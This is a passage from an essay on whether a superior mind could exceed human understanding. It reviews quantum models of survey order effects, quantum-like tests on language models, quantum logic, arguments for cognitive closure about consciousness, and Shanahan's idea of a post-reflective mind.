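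Together, the Pew surveys showed order effects that would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0004), while departures from the QQ equality were no larger than sampling error would produce (p = 0.46). But many of the surveys had small order effects, and the equality can't fail by much when order barely matters. The 17 studies with larger effects are a better test, and the departures were small in those too.

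### Classical explanations

Wang and colleagues challenged others to find a classical account, and several researchers have. The simplest account assumes that some people answer the second question by repeating their first answer. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments*, by David Kellen and colleagues, describes a class of such models that yields the QQ equality and fits the data about as well overall as the quantum model.

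Suppose that 40 per cent of respondents repeat their first answer and the rest answer the second question as if it had come first. Clinton's rating should then rise from the 50 per cent Gallup found when it asked about him first to 57 per cent when it asked about him second, and Gore's should fall from 68 to 61. Gallup's figures for the second question were 57 and 60. The equality also holds, because only people who don't repeat their first answer can give two different answers, and their chance of doing so doesn't depend on which question comes first.

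This version is too simple because it assumes that opinions of the two men are otherwise unrelated. If they were, 30 per cent of people would give different answers about the two, but only about 22 per cent did. People who trust one Democrat tend to trust the other. But we can divide respondents into groups with different opinions, such as Democrats and Republicans. Kang (2026) proves in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* that if the equality holds within every group, it also holds for the whole sample, provided that the mix of groups is the same in both question orders.

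A 1996 Gallup poll on race is a more serious problem for pure repetition. It asked whether many white people dislike black people, and whether many black people dislike white people. Each question got more yes answers when it came second, by 12 and 10 percentage points. Repetition can only move the two ratings by equal amounts in opposite directions, so it can't raise both. Kang also reports that Wang and colleagues found almost no relation between the size of order effects and the gap between the two ratings (r = 0.04), although a repetition model that satisfies the equality predicts a close one. Kellen and colleagues answer that treating all respondents as alike can make a correct classical model look wrong. These polls can't settle that dispute, because each person answered in only one order.

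The computer scientist Fintan Costello and the physicist Paul Watts offer a different explanation in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*. They argue that people judge how likely something is by sampling their memories and counting, with occasional errors. Thinking about Clinton leaves some memories more active than others, so people are more likely to draw on them when they turn to Gore. If honesty in one man is associated with honesty in the other, people become more likely to answer yes to the second question. They also derive the QQ equality from this account.

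Costello and Watts's model predicts the direction of each order effect, which the quantum model doesn't. The quantum model includes a number for how similar two questions are, but researchers can calculate it only from the order effect they want to explain. Costello and Watts found that their measure of how closely two answers go together correlated with the order effects across the surveys (r = 0.41), and more strongly in the 17 with the largest effects (r = 0.71). However, they calculated both quantities partly from the same answers, which may have produced some of the correlation.

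Costello and Watts have better evidence from experiments in which people estimate probabilities. Suppose that people misread one memory in ten. They will then estimate a true probability of 0.4 as 0.42 on average, and a true probability of 0.2 as 0.26. If an event with a probability of 0.4 consists of two separate cases with probabilities of 0.2 each, the estimates for the cases add up to 0.52. This exceeds the estimate for the whole event by 0.1, which is the error rate. But in the addition law, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0, two estimates are added and two are subtracted, so the errors cancel. In the experiments, people's estimates for the separate cases did add up to more than their estimate for the whole event, while their estimates satisfied the addition law on average. Costello and Watts argue that the quantum model can't reproduce both results.

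So the QQ equality seems to be a real regularity in how people answer questions, but it is poor evidence that quantum probability is the right theory of judgement.

### Remembering an answer

The quantum model also has trouble explaining why people repeat their answers. If you say that Clinton is honest, answer a question about Gore and then hear the Clinton question again, you will probably give the same answer. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, including Busemeyer, 2014) showed that standard quantum models can't account for both this repetition and order effects. In its worked example, a person who has said yes to A and then answers B has only a 0.625 probability of saying yes to A again.

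Busemeyer later defended the prediction that answers become less certain. In Busemeyer and Wang's *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (2017), 325 people answered one question, then another, then the first again, on 12 sets of issues, and the results supported the model. But a classical theorist would also expect some people to change their minds after thinking about a related question, so the number of reversals is better evidence than the fact that they occur.

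The other response is to use a more general theory of measurement. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, propose replacing projections with "quantum instruments", which allow a wider range of changes to a person's state. Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*, accept that plain projection doesn't account for memory and compare three models that do better. This generality makes the theory harder to refute. The QQ equality was the field's best evidence because the original model required it. Some general measurements violate the equality, so a failed test would rule out projections but not quantum cognition as a whole.

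Quantum-like judgement is a clear and testable idea, but whichever side is right, it can't be what makes a mind transcendent. If the quantum model is correct, the people who answered Gallup's questions in 1997 were already quantum-like. If a classical model is correct, a very simple process can look quantum-like from outside. There is also little reason to expect a better mind to be more quantum-like, because a mind that had already formed its opinions of Clinton and Gore, and remembered them, would give the same answers in either order.

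### A chatbot as a superposition of characters

Murray Shanahan and colleagues use another quantum word in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They compare a chatbot to someone playing 20 questions. A human player normally thinks of an object at the start and sticks to it. A chatbot need not choose anything. It can give answers that fit together, and any object that fits them all is still available when the time comes to reveal one. Shanahan and colleagues say that the possible objects exist "in superposition", and that the characters a chatbot might be playing do too. (A system that makes private notes before it answers could write an object down, and would then be playing like a person.)

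The image has caught on, and a 2024 paper is titled *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters*. But Shanahan's later essay *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes the same thing as "a distribution over possible characters", which is an ordinary probability distribution. In quantum theory, this would be a mixture, which Busemeyer and colleagues carefully distinguish from a superposition. A mixture describes a system that is in one of several states, with a probability for each, whereas a superposition is a single state with an amplitude for each possibility, like the state of a qubit.

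Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can cancel, as they do in a quantum computer. If two routes to the same result have amplitudes of +1/2 and −1/2, the result never happens. Adding the corresponding probabilities, 1/4 and 1/4, would instead give 1/2.

For example, suppose a conversation has left a chatbot equally likely to continue as a doctor or as a pirate. The doctor would say "aye" 2 per cent of the time and the pirate 60 per cent. If the chatbot is a mixture of the two, it will say "aye" 31 per cent of the time, and changing the odds of each character would still keep the figure between 2 and 60 per cent. A quantum superposition could produce a figure outside this range. But even if a chatbot did so, we couldn't conclude that its characters were interfering like waves, because it might have learned to avoid distinctive words when it is unclear which part to play.

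Shanahan and colleagues add that they aren't claiming that a chatbot explicitly represents its characters internally, in superposition or otherwise. Their picture is a useful way to think about a system that hasn't settled on a role, but it gives no reason to think the system's mind is stranger than an improvising actor's.

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use "superposition" in another sense. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Nelson Elhage and colleagues showing that a small network can store more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is something the network represents as a direction, such as whether a text is in French.

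Only two directions on a flat sheet of paper can be at right angles to each other, but we can draw five arrows on it, 72° apart, and let each represent a feature. If one feature is active, measuring how far the network's state extends along each arrow gives 1 for that feature's arrow and 0.31 or less for the others, so the feature is easy to identify. But if the first and third features are active together, their sum points along the second arrow and can be mistaken for the second feature. The scheme therefore works only when few features are active at a time. This is often the case, since most texts don't combine many features such as being in French, being about chess and being in verse.

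This kind of superposition involves no uncertainty. Each feature has a definite strength, and the network adds the features together. Contributions can be negative and can cancel, as in ordinary addition. The squared magnitudes of quantum amplitudes give the probabilities of measurement results, but no such rule applies to the vectors in a network. A network that packs its features tightly may be hard to interpret, but the difficulty comes from compression.

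### Quantum tests on language models

Several recent papers test language models for quantum-like behaviour. *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (2025) reports that language models violate Bell's inequalities, as entangled particles do. *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing* (2025) tests how models interpret ambiguous expressions and reports values from 1.2 to 2.8 for a quantity called S, with several runs above the classical limit of 2.

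S comes from a version of Bell's inequality known as CHSH. The test has two questions, and each comes in two versions. We score every answer as +1 or −1. Call the answers to the two versions of the first question a and a′, and the answers to the two versions of the second b and b′. In each trial, we use one version of each question and multiply the two scores. S is the average product for three of the combinations minus the average for the fourth. If every version has a fixed answer, then

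ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′)

Since b and b′ are each +1 or −1, one of the brackets is 0 and the other is +2 or −2. The whole expression is therefore +2 or −2, and its average can't go above 2. With entangled particles, the average can reach about 2.83.

Physicists find this astonishing because the particles can be too far apart for any signal to pass between them during the measurements. A language model, however, can receive both questions in one prompt. A

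 program of a few lines that received both could score 4, higher than any quantum system can reach, by giving matching answers except when both questions are in their second version, and opposite answers then. Bell's theorem guarantees that two ordinary computers that can't communicate will not exceed 2 on average, even if they share random numbers. So if chatbots on ordinary chips exceed 2 in a fair test, information about one question must have influenced the answer to the other. This shows that context affects how a model interprets words, as it does for any competent reader.

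*The production of meaning in the processing of natural language* (2026) goes further and concludes that no fixed assignment of meanings to a model's internal representations can fully explain how it interprets language. This may be right, but "bank" has no fixed meaning in English either, and we understand it from the rest of the sentence. The paper also compared models whose sizes differed by a factor of about 10,000, and found that the rate of violations had a weak negative correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. We would expect better models to show more quantum-like behaviour if it were a sign of a higher kind of mind.

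Kang ran the survey test on a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with 18 pairs of questions, some of them from the Gallup polls. Kang offered the model two answers to each question, labelled with letters or as yes and no, and recorded the probability of each. Kang then inserted each possible first answer into the conversation and recorded the probabilities for the second question. The QQ equality failed for 13 pairs and held, within a small margin, for 5.

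Neither number means much. For 17 of the 18 pairs, the model was more than 99 per cent certain of its answer at most of the points Kang measured, which left little variation to study. Swapping the letters A and B between the two answers changed the verdict for 4 of the 13 pairs where Kang tried it. In one of the successes, the model said yes to both questions with a probability of 0.39 and no to both otherwise when they were asked in one order, but always said no to both in the other order. The order mattered a great deal, but the model never gave different answers to the two questions, so the equality held trivially. When the model was asked to play a survey respondent, 7 of the 8 pairs tested still gave nearly fixed answers.

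Kang also applied a stricter test of whether the results depend on context more than one question's direct influence on the other can explain. A pair of questions passes only if the QQ equality fails by more than the sum of the two order effects. No pair clearly passed, though a few were too close to call. Data that satisfy the equality exactly can never count as contextual by this test, because the failure is then zero. The surveys that Wang and colleagues cite as revealing the "quantum nature" of human judgement would not qualify.

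A clear pass would rule out a family of simple explanations of how the model answers. Kang notes that another group has reported such a pass for language models in a task about pronouns. But these models run on ordinary chips, so ordinary computation can produce any quantum-like pattern found in their answers.

### A different logic

The most radical proposal is that quantum mechanics should change logic itself. Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann worked out the idea in 1936. It concerns the distributive law, under which "p, and either q or r" is equivalent to "either p and q, or p and r". For example, if Anna is in Paris and is either eating or sleeping, then she is either in Paris and eating, or in Paris and sleeping.

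An electron has a property called spin. If we measure it along any axis, we get one of two results, up or down. Take an electron that is certain to give "up" along a horizontal axis, and consider three statements:

- p: the spin is up along the horizontal axis.
- q: the spin is up along the vertical axis.
- r: the spin is down along the vertical axis.

In quantum logic, each statement corresponds to a line through the centre of a space, like the lines for yes in the survey model. "And" means the part that two lines share. "Or" means the smallest line, plane or larger space that contains both. The lines for q and r are at right angles, so "q or r" is the whole plane, and it is true of every electron. "p and (q or r)" is therefore the same as p, which is true of our electron. But the line for p lies at 45° to the other two and meets them only at the centre, which represents no possible state.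 So "p and q" is false, "p and r" is false, and "(p and q) or (p and r)" is therefore false too, which violates the distributive law.

Putnam argued in his 1968 essay *Is Logic Empirical?* that we should take this literally. Philosophers once thought that Euclid's geometry was a necessary truth, but Einstein's theory of gravity led physicists to give it up as a description of space. Putnam thought physics could lead us to revise logic too, and that the puzzles of quantum mechanics come from using the wrong logic. If we dropped the distributive law, he claimed, we could say that the electron has both a definite vertical spin and a definite horizontal one, and that measurements reveal what was already there.

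Many philosophers objected that this changes the meaning of "or". In everyday English, "q or r" is true only if at least one of the two is true. In quantum logic, it can be true when neither is, because the electron's line can lie in the plane without being either of the lines that span it. Defining this new connective doesn't refute the law for the everyday "or".

Michael Dummett made a related objection to Putnam's claim that the electron has both spins. If its vertical spin is either up or down, then one of those two statements is true together with p, so the distributive law holds after all. It is hard to see how Putnam could both keep the definite values and give up the law. Saul Kripke objected that nobody can adopt a logic on the basis of evidence, because working out what the evidence supports already requires logic. Physicists also use ordinary mathematics, including the distributive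 law, to prove their theorems about quantum states, even the theorems behind quantum logic. Putnam eventually abandoned the proposal.

His comparison with geometry may still be partly right, in that evidence might one day persuade us to revise a law of logic. But suppose Putnam was right about everything, and some future mind reasons in quantum logic as naturally as we reason about Anna in Paris. That alone wouldn't put the mind beyond our understanding, because people invented quantum logic and a student can learn its rules in an afternoon. We could translate the mind's "or" as "the state lies in the smallest space that contains both". We would also agree with it about most things, because the distributive law fails only for statements about incompatible quantities, such as spins along different axes. Quantum logic and ordinary logic give the same results for statements about where Anna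 is and whether she is asleep.

A beginner can follow the rules of a logic without thinking in it, as the clerks could run a program without understanding its output. But physicists who work with spin every day stop expecting an electron to have a definite value along every axis, and they can tell without calculating which inferences are safe. They seem to have learned, with ordinary human brains, to think about electrons in much the way quantum logic describes.

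## Problems that human minds may be unable to solve

Physicists have learned to reason easily about quantum spin, although evolution never prepared anyone to do so. A future mind would therefore have concepts that humans can't acquire only if no amount of teaching could get them across to us. Philosophers call this inability cognitive closure, and some think it already prevents us from understanding the explanation of consciousness.

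### The argument from evolved limits

The case for cognitive closure starts from biology:

1. Every mind that evolved has limits on what it can think, because of how it is built.
2. Human minds evolved.
3. So human minds have limits of this kind.
4. Nothing guarantees that every truth lies within those limits.
5. So some truths may be closed to us.
6. A mind built differently might grasp some of those truths.

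According to *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), the linguist Noam Chomsky considers it a truism that human thought has limits. He distinguishes problems, which people can solve in principle, from mysteries, which they can't.

Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure". In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (McGinn, 1989), he calls a type of mind closed to a property or theory if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats can't, and humans may be able to grasp things that monkeys can't. Electrons are real even though no monkey can think about them.

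*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) sets out three conditions for cognitive closure. The obstacle must lie in the mind itself, hold in principle, and block access completely, so ordinary ignorance doesn't count. Our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe isn't closure, because any other creature in our position would face the same limit. The halting problem isn't closure either, because neither we nor any ordinary computer can solve it.

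The argument establishes very little, since it concludes only that some truths "may" be closed to us. The first premise is also weaker than it looks. We can write any whole number with ten digits and a simple rule, but we can't write the exact square root of two as a finite string of digits. So a system with a fixed structure may cover all of one subject and only part of another, and we can't tell from evolution which is true of human minds and the universe. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, therefore calls the move from step 3 to closure unwarranted.

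### McGinn on the brain and consciousness

McGinn's example of a closed truth is the explanation of how brains produce conscious experience. We know that brains produce it and that kidneys don't, but nobody understands how grey tissue gives rise to the experience of seeing yellow. McGinn assumes that some natural property of the brain explains this, because the alternative is a miracle. He calls this property P and argues that we cannot form a concept of it.

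We might look for P by introspection or by examining the brain. Through introspection we learn what seeing yellow is like, but not how the experience depends on the brain. When we examine the brain, our senses show us things with shapes, sizes and positions, and McGinn thinks that no property of this sort could make the link between brain and experience intelligible. He invites readers to imagine seeing something in a brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail.

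Scientists also infer many things they can't perceive. McGinn replies that the concepts we reach by inference resemble the observations we start from. We get the idea of a molecule, for example, by imagining smaller versions of ordinary objects. If the observations are all physical, the best explanation of them will be physical too. We will never have to include consciousness in that explanation, so we will never have to include P.

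McGinn also argues that we couldn't fully understand a complete theory of how brains produce experience. Such a theory would have to explain what a bat experiences when it finds its way by echoes, as well as what we experience. He says we can't form the concept of the bat's experience, just as someone born blind can't form the concept of what red looks like.

If McGinn is right, greater general intelligence wouldn't help solve the mind-body problem. He says that our descendants could have frontal lobes of any size and still fail to solve it, as long as they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. A mind that could solve it would have to think about brains and experiences roughly as we think about numbers, without relying on either source. This is one of the few specific descriptions of a mind that differs from ours in kind. But McGinn can only "just about" make sense of it,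 and he wouldn't be surprised if no possible mind could solve the problem. In that case, a superintelligence would have no advantage over us in explaining consciousness.

The weakest part of McGinn's case is his claim about inference. He considers introspection and brain research separately, but researchers can use them together. They can record activity in someone's visual cortex while the person reports what they see, and look for a theory that explains both. McGinn can't object that the two kinds of evidence come from different faculties, because he argues elsewhere in the paper that we can understand how things we know through different faculties are connected. If he replied that this research yields only correlations, he would still need to argue that nobody could ever invent a concept to explain them. His remarks about molecules don't show this, because physicists have invented concepts,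 such as the amplitudes of quantum theory, that aren't small versions of anything we see.

The argument about bats is stronger, but it applies to other minds too. A superintelligence that had never experienced anything like echolocation would have the same gap in its understanding as we do. A posthuman that could give itself new senses might fill more of these gaps, and would then differ from us roughly as sighted people differ from people born blind.

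McGinn's views have developed since 1989. In *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, Kuhn presents the argument as an early view of McGinn's, and he has revised his account of it after hearing from McGinn.

### Nagel and Fodor

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that some facts may lie permanently beyond human concepts. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he asked readers to consider people who permanently have the mental age of a nine-year-old and can't understand Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. The equations would still be true if everyone were like that. A philosopher among them would be wrong to claim that reality contained only what people could conceive of, and we might be wrong to claim the same.

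Nagel's example supports step 4 without relying on evolution. It shows that closure is a coherent idea, since we can describe people who are closed to something. But we can identify their limit only because some of us understand the equations, and we can't identify our own limits in this way.

Nagel is more hopeful than McGinn about understanding consciousness. He suggests that we might develop an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences that people who have never had them could understand. McGinn answers that this wouldn't explain how the subjective side of experience depends on the brain.

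The philosopher Jerry Fodor defends a more general version of the first premise. As Boudry and colleagues report, he holds that every finite mind, however it came about, has a built-in structure that limits what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". The same would be true of any superintelligence. It might have thoughts that are closed to us while some of ours are closed to it, so closure alone doesn't place one mind above another.

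Fodor nevertheless doubted McGinn's conclusion. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, his review of McGinn's book in the London Review of Books, he agreed that consciousness is a real problem and that nobody has had any good ideas about it. But he asked how having no explanation of consciousness differs from having one that only God can understand. In his view, the only substantive notion of explanation we have is explanation for us. He objects to step 6, which assumes that something we can't grasp could still be an explanation for another mind.

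Fodor's question has at least a partial answer. Suppose a machine predicts what people will experience after entirely new changes to their brains, and those people confirm its predictions. Suppose it can also design a drug that removes one kind of pain and affects nothing else. If we couldn't understand its explanation of how it does these things, we would still have some reason to think that it understood something we didn't. But it might only have found very good correlations, and we couldn't tell which from its success alone.

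### Questions we can ask and questions we can't

A dog can't solve problems about prime numbers, but it can't wonder about them either. People do wonder about consciousness. The comparison with animals therefore suggests at most that there are questions we can't ask, and doesn't show that there are questions we can ask but never answer.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett relies on this difference in his reply to McGinn. Boudry and colleagues quote him as saying that anyone who frames a question and declares it unanswerable starts "the very process that might well prove you wrong". In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he notes that Chomsky and Fodor think an English speaker can in principle understand infinitely many sentences. If some sequence of sentences states the solution to the problem of consciousness, he asks why we couldn't understand those sentences too. He is challenging the comparison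 with other species that makes steps 3 to 5 look natural, since no other species has language like ours.

The argument from language overlooks the difference between working out a sentence's grammar and understanding it. An eight-year-old can work out the grammar of "Every subgroup of index two is normal" without understanding any of the mathematics. The solution to a problem may also need words that English doesn't have yet, and we can learn a new word only if we can acquire the concept it expresses.

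Dennett's other reply is more persuasive. In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (Dennett, 1991), he says computer simulations had let people consider hypotheses that were "simply unframable" a few years earlier. This undermines claims of permanent closure, because a question nobody can ask today may become ordinary later. According to Vlerick and Boudry, Dennett also complained that McGinn hadn't looked at the concepts the new technology had made available.

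McGinn replies to the claim that we must be able to answer any question we can ask. He imagines a mind that works as the philosopher David Hume thought ours does, with every idea copied from something it has perceived. Such a mind couldn't think about atoms, so it couldn't explain why ice melts. It might still notice that melting needs an explanation, and it would then have a question it could never answer. The example is coherent, and Dennett's remark doesn't rule it out, because a mind can start an inquiry without being able to finish it.

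But people often ask questions before they have the concepts to answer them. In 1850, people could ask what kept the sun hot, and they already knew that burning coal couldn't do it for long enough. The answer was nuclear fusion, which nobody at the time could have described. Someone in 1850 might have felt about the sun much as McGinn does about consciousness. McGinn accepts that a long failure to solve a problem doesn't prove we can't solve it. He also says that the philosopher John Locke seems to have been wrong to think we could never understand the nature of matter.

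Nobody can give an example of a question that humans can't ask. The idea of such a question still makes sense, because chimpanzees can't ask questions about prime numbers. We have no way to find out from our own case how many such questions there are.

### Finding a theory and feeling that we understand it

"Understanding" can mean having an accurate theory of something, or feeling that the theory makes sense. Vlerick and Boudry use "representational closure" to mean that we could never have the true theory, and "psychological closure" to mean that we could never grasp it intuitively. They accuse McGinn of arguing for psychological closure but concluding that we face representational closure.

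Boudry and colleagues illustrate their distinction with a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Each corner has four coordinates, each either 0 or 1, so there are 2^4 = 16 corners. Four edges meet at each corner and each edge joins two corners, so there are 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges. We can be sure of these numbers without being able to picture a tesseract. Similarly, engineers correct satellite navigation for the effects of curved spacetime, although nobody can picture spacetime curving as easily as an apple falling.

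A theory can also feel right and be false. People understood Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the Earth, but it didn't describe the solar system correctly. Vlerick and Boudry conclude that a feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a true theory, so McGinn can't infer from our bafflement that the truth is out of reach. They are attacking the example that was supposed to strengthen step 5 from "may be closed" to "is closed".

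The accusation is only partly fair to McGinn's 1989 paper. It applies when he asks readers to imagine a visible property that would remove the mystery, since failing to imagine something is a fact about our psychology. But his argument about inference concerns how we form concepts, not how we feel about them. He even thinks that we would stop being puzzled if God simply gave us the concept of P, so he had already distinguished a missing concept from a theory that we have but can't make sense of. Vlerick and Boudry accept that they haven't shown that humans are open to every truth.

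An accurate theory of consciousness might still not satisfy us. It might correctly predict what people report from what happens in their brains, even in cases unlike any researchers had studied, and still leave us wondering why those brain events feel like anything. McGinn would say that it wasn't the full explanation. People made a similar complaint about Newton's theory of gravity, which described how the sun pulls on the Earth across empty space without explaining how this could happen. Astronomers used it with great success anyway, and later generations found the pull much less strange.

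Quantum mechanics also seems less strange to physicists after years of working with it. Boudry and colleagues think this happens partly through analogies, such as the one between quantum states and ordinary waves. An analogy can build on an earlier one. For example, Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, which Newton had explained by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain.

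If our only limit were psychological, a superintelligence might find things obvious that we have to work out with equations. We would be like someone using a dictionary to talk with a native speaker, much slower but able to get the same information.

### Instruments, notation and groups

Boudry and colleagues object most strongly to step 3, which moves from the limits of a brain to the limits of people. They accept that an unaided brain has limits, but say that people rarely rely on their brains alone. We can't see ultraviolet light or hear ultrasound, so we build instruments that convert them into signals we can detect. Nobody could predict the future climate in their head, but scientists can do it with mathematics and computers. Probably no single scientist understands everything involved in the discovery of the Higgs boson, but Boudry and colleagues think the scientific community does.

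In one thought experiment, alien anthropologists visit Earth 40,000 years ago. They notice that humans evolved among medium-sized objects that move slowly in weak gravity, and conclude that the species will never understand curved spacetime or quantum mechanics unless its biology changes. They would have been wrong, because our brains have hardly changed since then and we now teach both subjects to students.

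The story is a good reason not to infer a particular limit from our evolutionary past. But it is an example of success, and if there are questions we can't ask, our failures to answer them leave no record. The history of science would then make human minds seem more capable than they are.

The examples of tools also show different things. With an ultrasound detector, we can measure the pitch of a bat's call but not learn what the bat experiences, so the detector doesn't affect Nagel's case. A group of physicists can divide up a calculation that is too long for any one of them, and each can usually learn a colleague's part with enough time. If they all lacked the same concept, adding more physicists wouldn't directly supply it, but one of them might invent it, and notation and conversation make that more likely. No single person invented modern algebra, and schoolchildren now use ideas that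 the best ancient mathematicians didn't have.

Tools help only those who can use them, so a blackboard does not bring a chimpanzee closer to algebra. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, while people are like universal computers, which can take on new tasks indefinitely. This resembles David Deutsch's view and has the same weakness, because a brain that can run any program may still lack the program it needs. An endless supply of new combinations also does not guarantee that we will reach every solution, just as a bishop on a chessboard can keep moving forever without landing on a square of the other colour.

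Boudry and colleagues recognise that progress might become very slow. They compare this to sinking into a swamp, where each step takes more effort, rather than hitting a wall. If human minds face only a swamp, a transcendent mind would get further than we do because it was stronger, but we could in principle reach the same truths. It could reach truths that we never could, even with unlimited help, only if we faced a wall.

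Finally, Boudry and colleagues demand that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery show that no possible combination of tools would bring us closer to solving it. This is fair to McGinn, who claims to know that humans can't solve a particular problem, but it would be unfair to someone who claims only that some truths may be beyond our understanding, since no one could survey every tool that people might invent. Boudry and colleagues accept that we can't rule out permanent limits.

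### Shanahan's post-reflective mind

Everyone in this debate describes a superior mind mainly by what it would know and we wouldn't. Shanahan instead tries to say what it would be like. In *Satori Before Singularity* (satori is a Zen Buddhist term for awakening), he describes a mind that has stopped being troubled by the questions McGinn thinks we can't answer. He distinguishes four conditions:

- **Non-reflective:** the creature can't tell how things seem from how they are. Shanahan puts human infants and many animals here.
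- **Pre-reflective:** the creature knows that it can be mistaken, and can form hypotheses and test them. It could wonder whether it is mistaken about everything, but it hasn't done so.
- **Reflective:** the creature has had that thought, which Shanahan calls Cartesian after René Descartes. Perhaps all these objects are illusions, and the only certainty is that I am thinking. It now regards itself as a subject cut off from the world, and wonders how its mind relates to matter.
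- **Post-reflective:** the creature has struggled with these questions for a long time and no longer feels that they need an answer.

For example, a stick half under water looks bent. A pre-reflective child can pull it out to check whether it is really bent. A reflective adult may then ask whether the whole world could be a similar illusion. A post-reflective person would know this question well and understand why it troubles people, but would feel no need to prove that the world is real or to deny it.

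Shanahan agrees with McGinn that something in human minds prevents us from settling the problem of consciousness, but McGinn thinks we lack a concept, while Shanahan blames an ingrained habit of metaphysical thinking. When we say tomatoes are fruits or Britain is a democracy, we know how to settle a disagreement, perhaps by looking at a tomato or by clarifying what we mean by democracy. When we ask what consciousness is, we feel sure there is a definite answer, but no observation would settle it and a new definition wouldn't satisfy us. Shanahan thinks it is also a mistake to insist that there is no answer, so we are stuck between the two positions.

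Shanahan finds a way out in the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that a sensation is "not a something, but not a nothing either". Shanahan takes this as an attempt to change the reader's attitude, not as a theory of sensations. He compares it to a Buddhist text in which the Buddha declines to answer ten metaphysical questions, including one about mind and body. When asked whether he has any position, the Buddha replies that an enlightened person has done away with positions.

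This change of attitude would affect practical questions, such as whether to have your mind copied into a computer and your body destroyed. Most people would want to know whether they would survive, and would feel that the question must have an answer. A post-reflective being could know everything about the procedure and feel that nothing was left to find out.

Shanahan thinks that evolution makes this attitude very hard for humans. Our minds evolved mainly to keep individual organisms and their offspring alive, so a strong sense of a separate, lasting self is part of how we think. An AI wouldn't need to inherit it. He adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Campbell about creatures that often split in two and often merge, passing on their memories each time. In Shanahan's version, they have enough time between these events to complete a train of thought. They could still do science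 and would still consider whether everything might be an illusion, but they would more naturally conclude "there is thought" than Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Software could split and merge more easily than animals, because computers can copy and join stored memories.

He also suggests, more speculatively, that any truly creative mind may have to pass through these stages. A post-reflective AI might also not want to reproduce or improve itself. If every superior mind were like this, the intelligence explosion that Good predicted would stop after its first step.

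### Whether we could recognise such a mind

Shanahan says it would be rash to insist that no human could reach the post-reflective condition. He suggests that a few people may have done so after decades of mental training, although reliable evidence is scarce. If they have, then humans can reach it, and an AI would differ from us only in how easily it got there. Shanahan also allows that an AI no more intelligent than humans might become post-reflective, and by his definition it would then count as superior to us.

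It would also be hard to tell a post-reflective mind from a pre-reflective one, as Shanahan acknowledges. Both are silent about metaphysics, one because it has finished with the questions and the other because it has never asked them. Bertrand Russell accused the later Wittgenstein of having grown tired of serious thinking. We could ask the mind to explain the questions and say why they no longer troubled it, which a young child couldn't do. But a student who had read Wittgenstein could give the right answers and still worry about death.

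Behaviour would be better evidence, though it can mislead too. Shanahan mentions the Buddhist monk Thích Quảng Đức, who remained composed while he burned himself to death in protest at religious oppression. This suggests an extraordinary lack of concern for his own survival, but Shanahan points out that a martyr who expects to be reborn still believes in a lasting self.

Losing the sense of a lasting self might not make the problem of consciousness go away. Campbell's creatures might not care which of them survived a merger, but one of them could still notice a pain and ask how it arises from the circuits that run its mind. McGinn's question arises whether the creature thinks "there is pain" or "I am in pain". Shanahan's thought experiment doesn't show that the habit of asking what consciousness really is would disappear along with the self, as his argument requires.

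Whether the post-reflective mind is superior depends on whether the problem of consciousness is a confusion. If it is, a mind that has freed itself from the problem has made progress, but if McGinn is right that there is an explanation we can't reach, that mind has stopped looking for something real. An engineer could build a machine that never raised the question, but this wouldn't tell us which view is right.

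Shanahan returned to these ideas in his 2025 essay *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, now considering existing AI systems. He asks whether any conception of consciousness could fit a system without a body, and how time and selfhood would appear to it. A conversation with a chatbot can stop for a week and resume as if no time had passed, and a user can continue it in two different directions from the same point, much as Campbell's creatures split. Shanahan finds that describing such an entity stretches the language of consciousness to breaking point and leads to something like emptiness in the Buddhist sense. He thinks the attempt may help loosen our own attachment to the divide between subject and object. This is a more modest use of strange minds than in 2012, since the people who imagine them may be the ones who change. Chatbots also lack the clean start he imagined for his AI,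 because they learn from human writing, in which people often wonder who they are.

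## Whether a mind could be impossible to interpret

Shanahan's post-reflective mind would be unusual, but we could still say what it believed and what it no longer worried about. A more radical claim is that some mind might be impossible to interpret, meaning that no one could work out what it believes, wants and means from what it says and does. Philosophers have long disputed whether something so alien would still be a mind.

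In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the character Demea holds that God's mind is perfectly simple, never changes and is nothing like ours. Another character, Cleanthes, replies that thinking involves distinct thoughts and feelings that follow one another, and that anything without them cannot reason, want or love and "is no mind at all". He adds that people who call God wholly incomprehensible hardly differ from atheists who say that the cause of the universe is unknown.

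Cleanthes has a good argument against Demea, because a thing that never changes can't work anything out. But a posthuman's thoughts could follow one another and still differ from ours in almost every other way. To rule out such a mind, we would need to know how much something must have in common with us to count as a mind.

### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Donald Davidson offered an answer in his essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He was attacking the idea that different peoples, or scientists of different periods, might have such different concepts that neither could express the other's thoughts. His argument runs roughly as follows:

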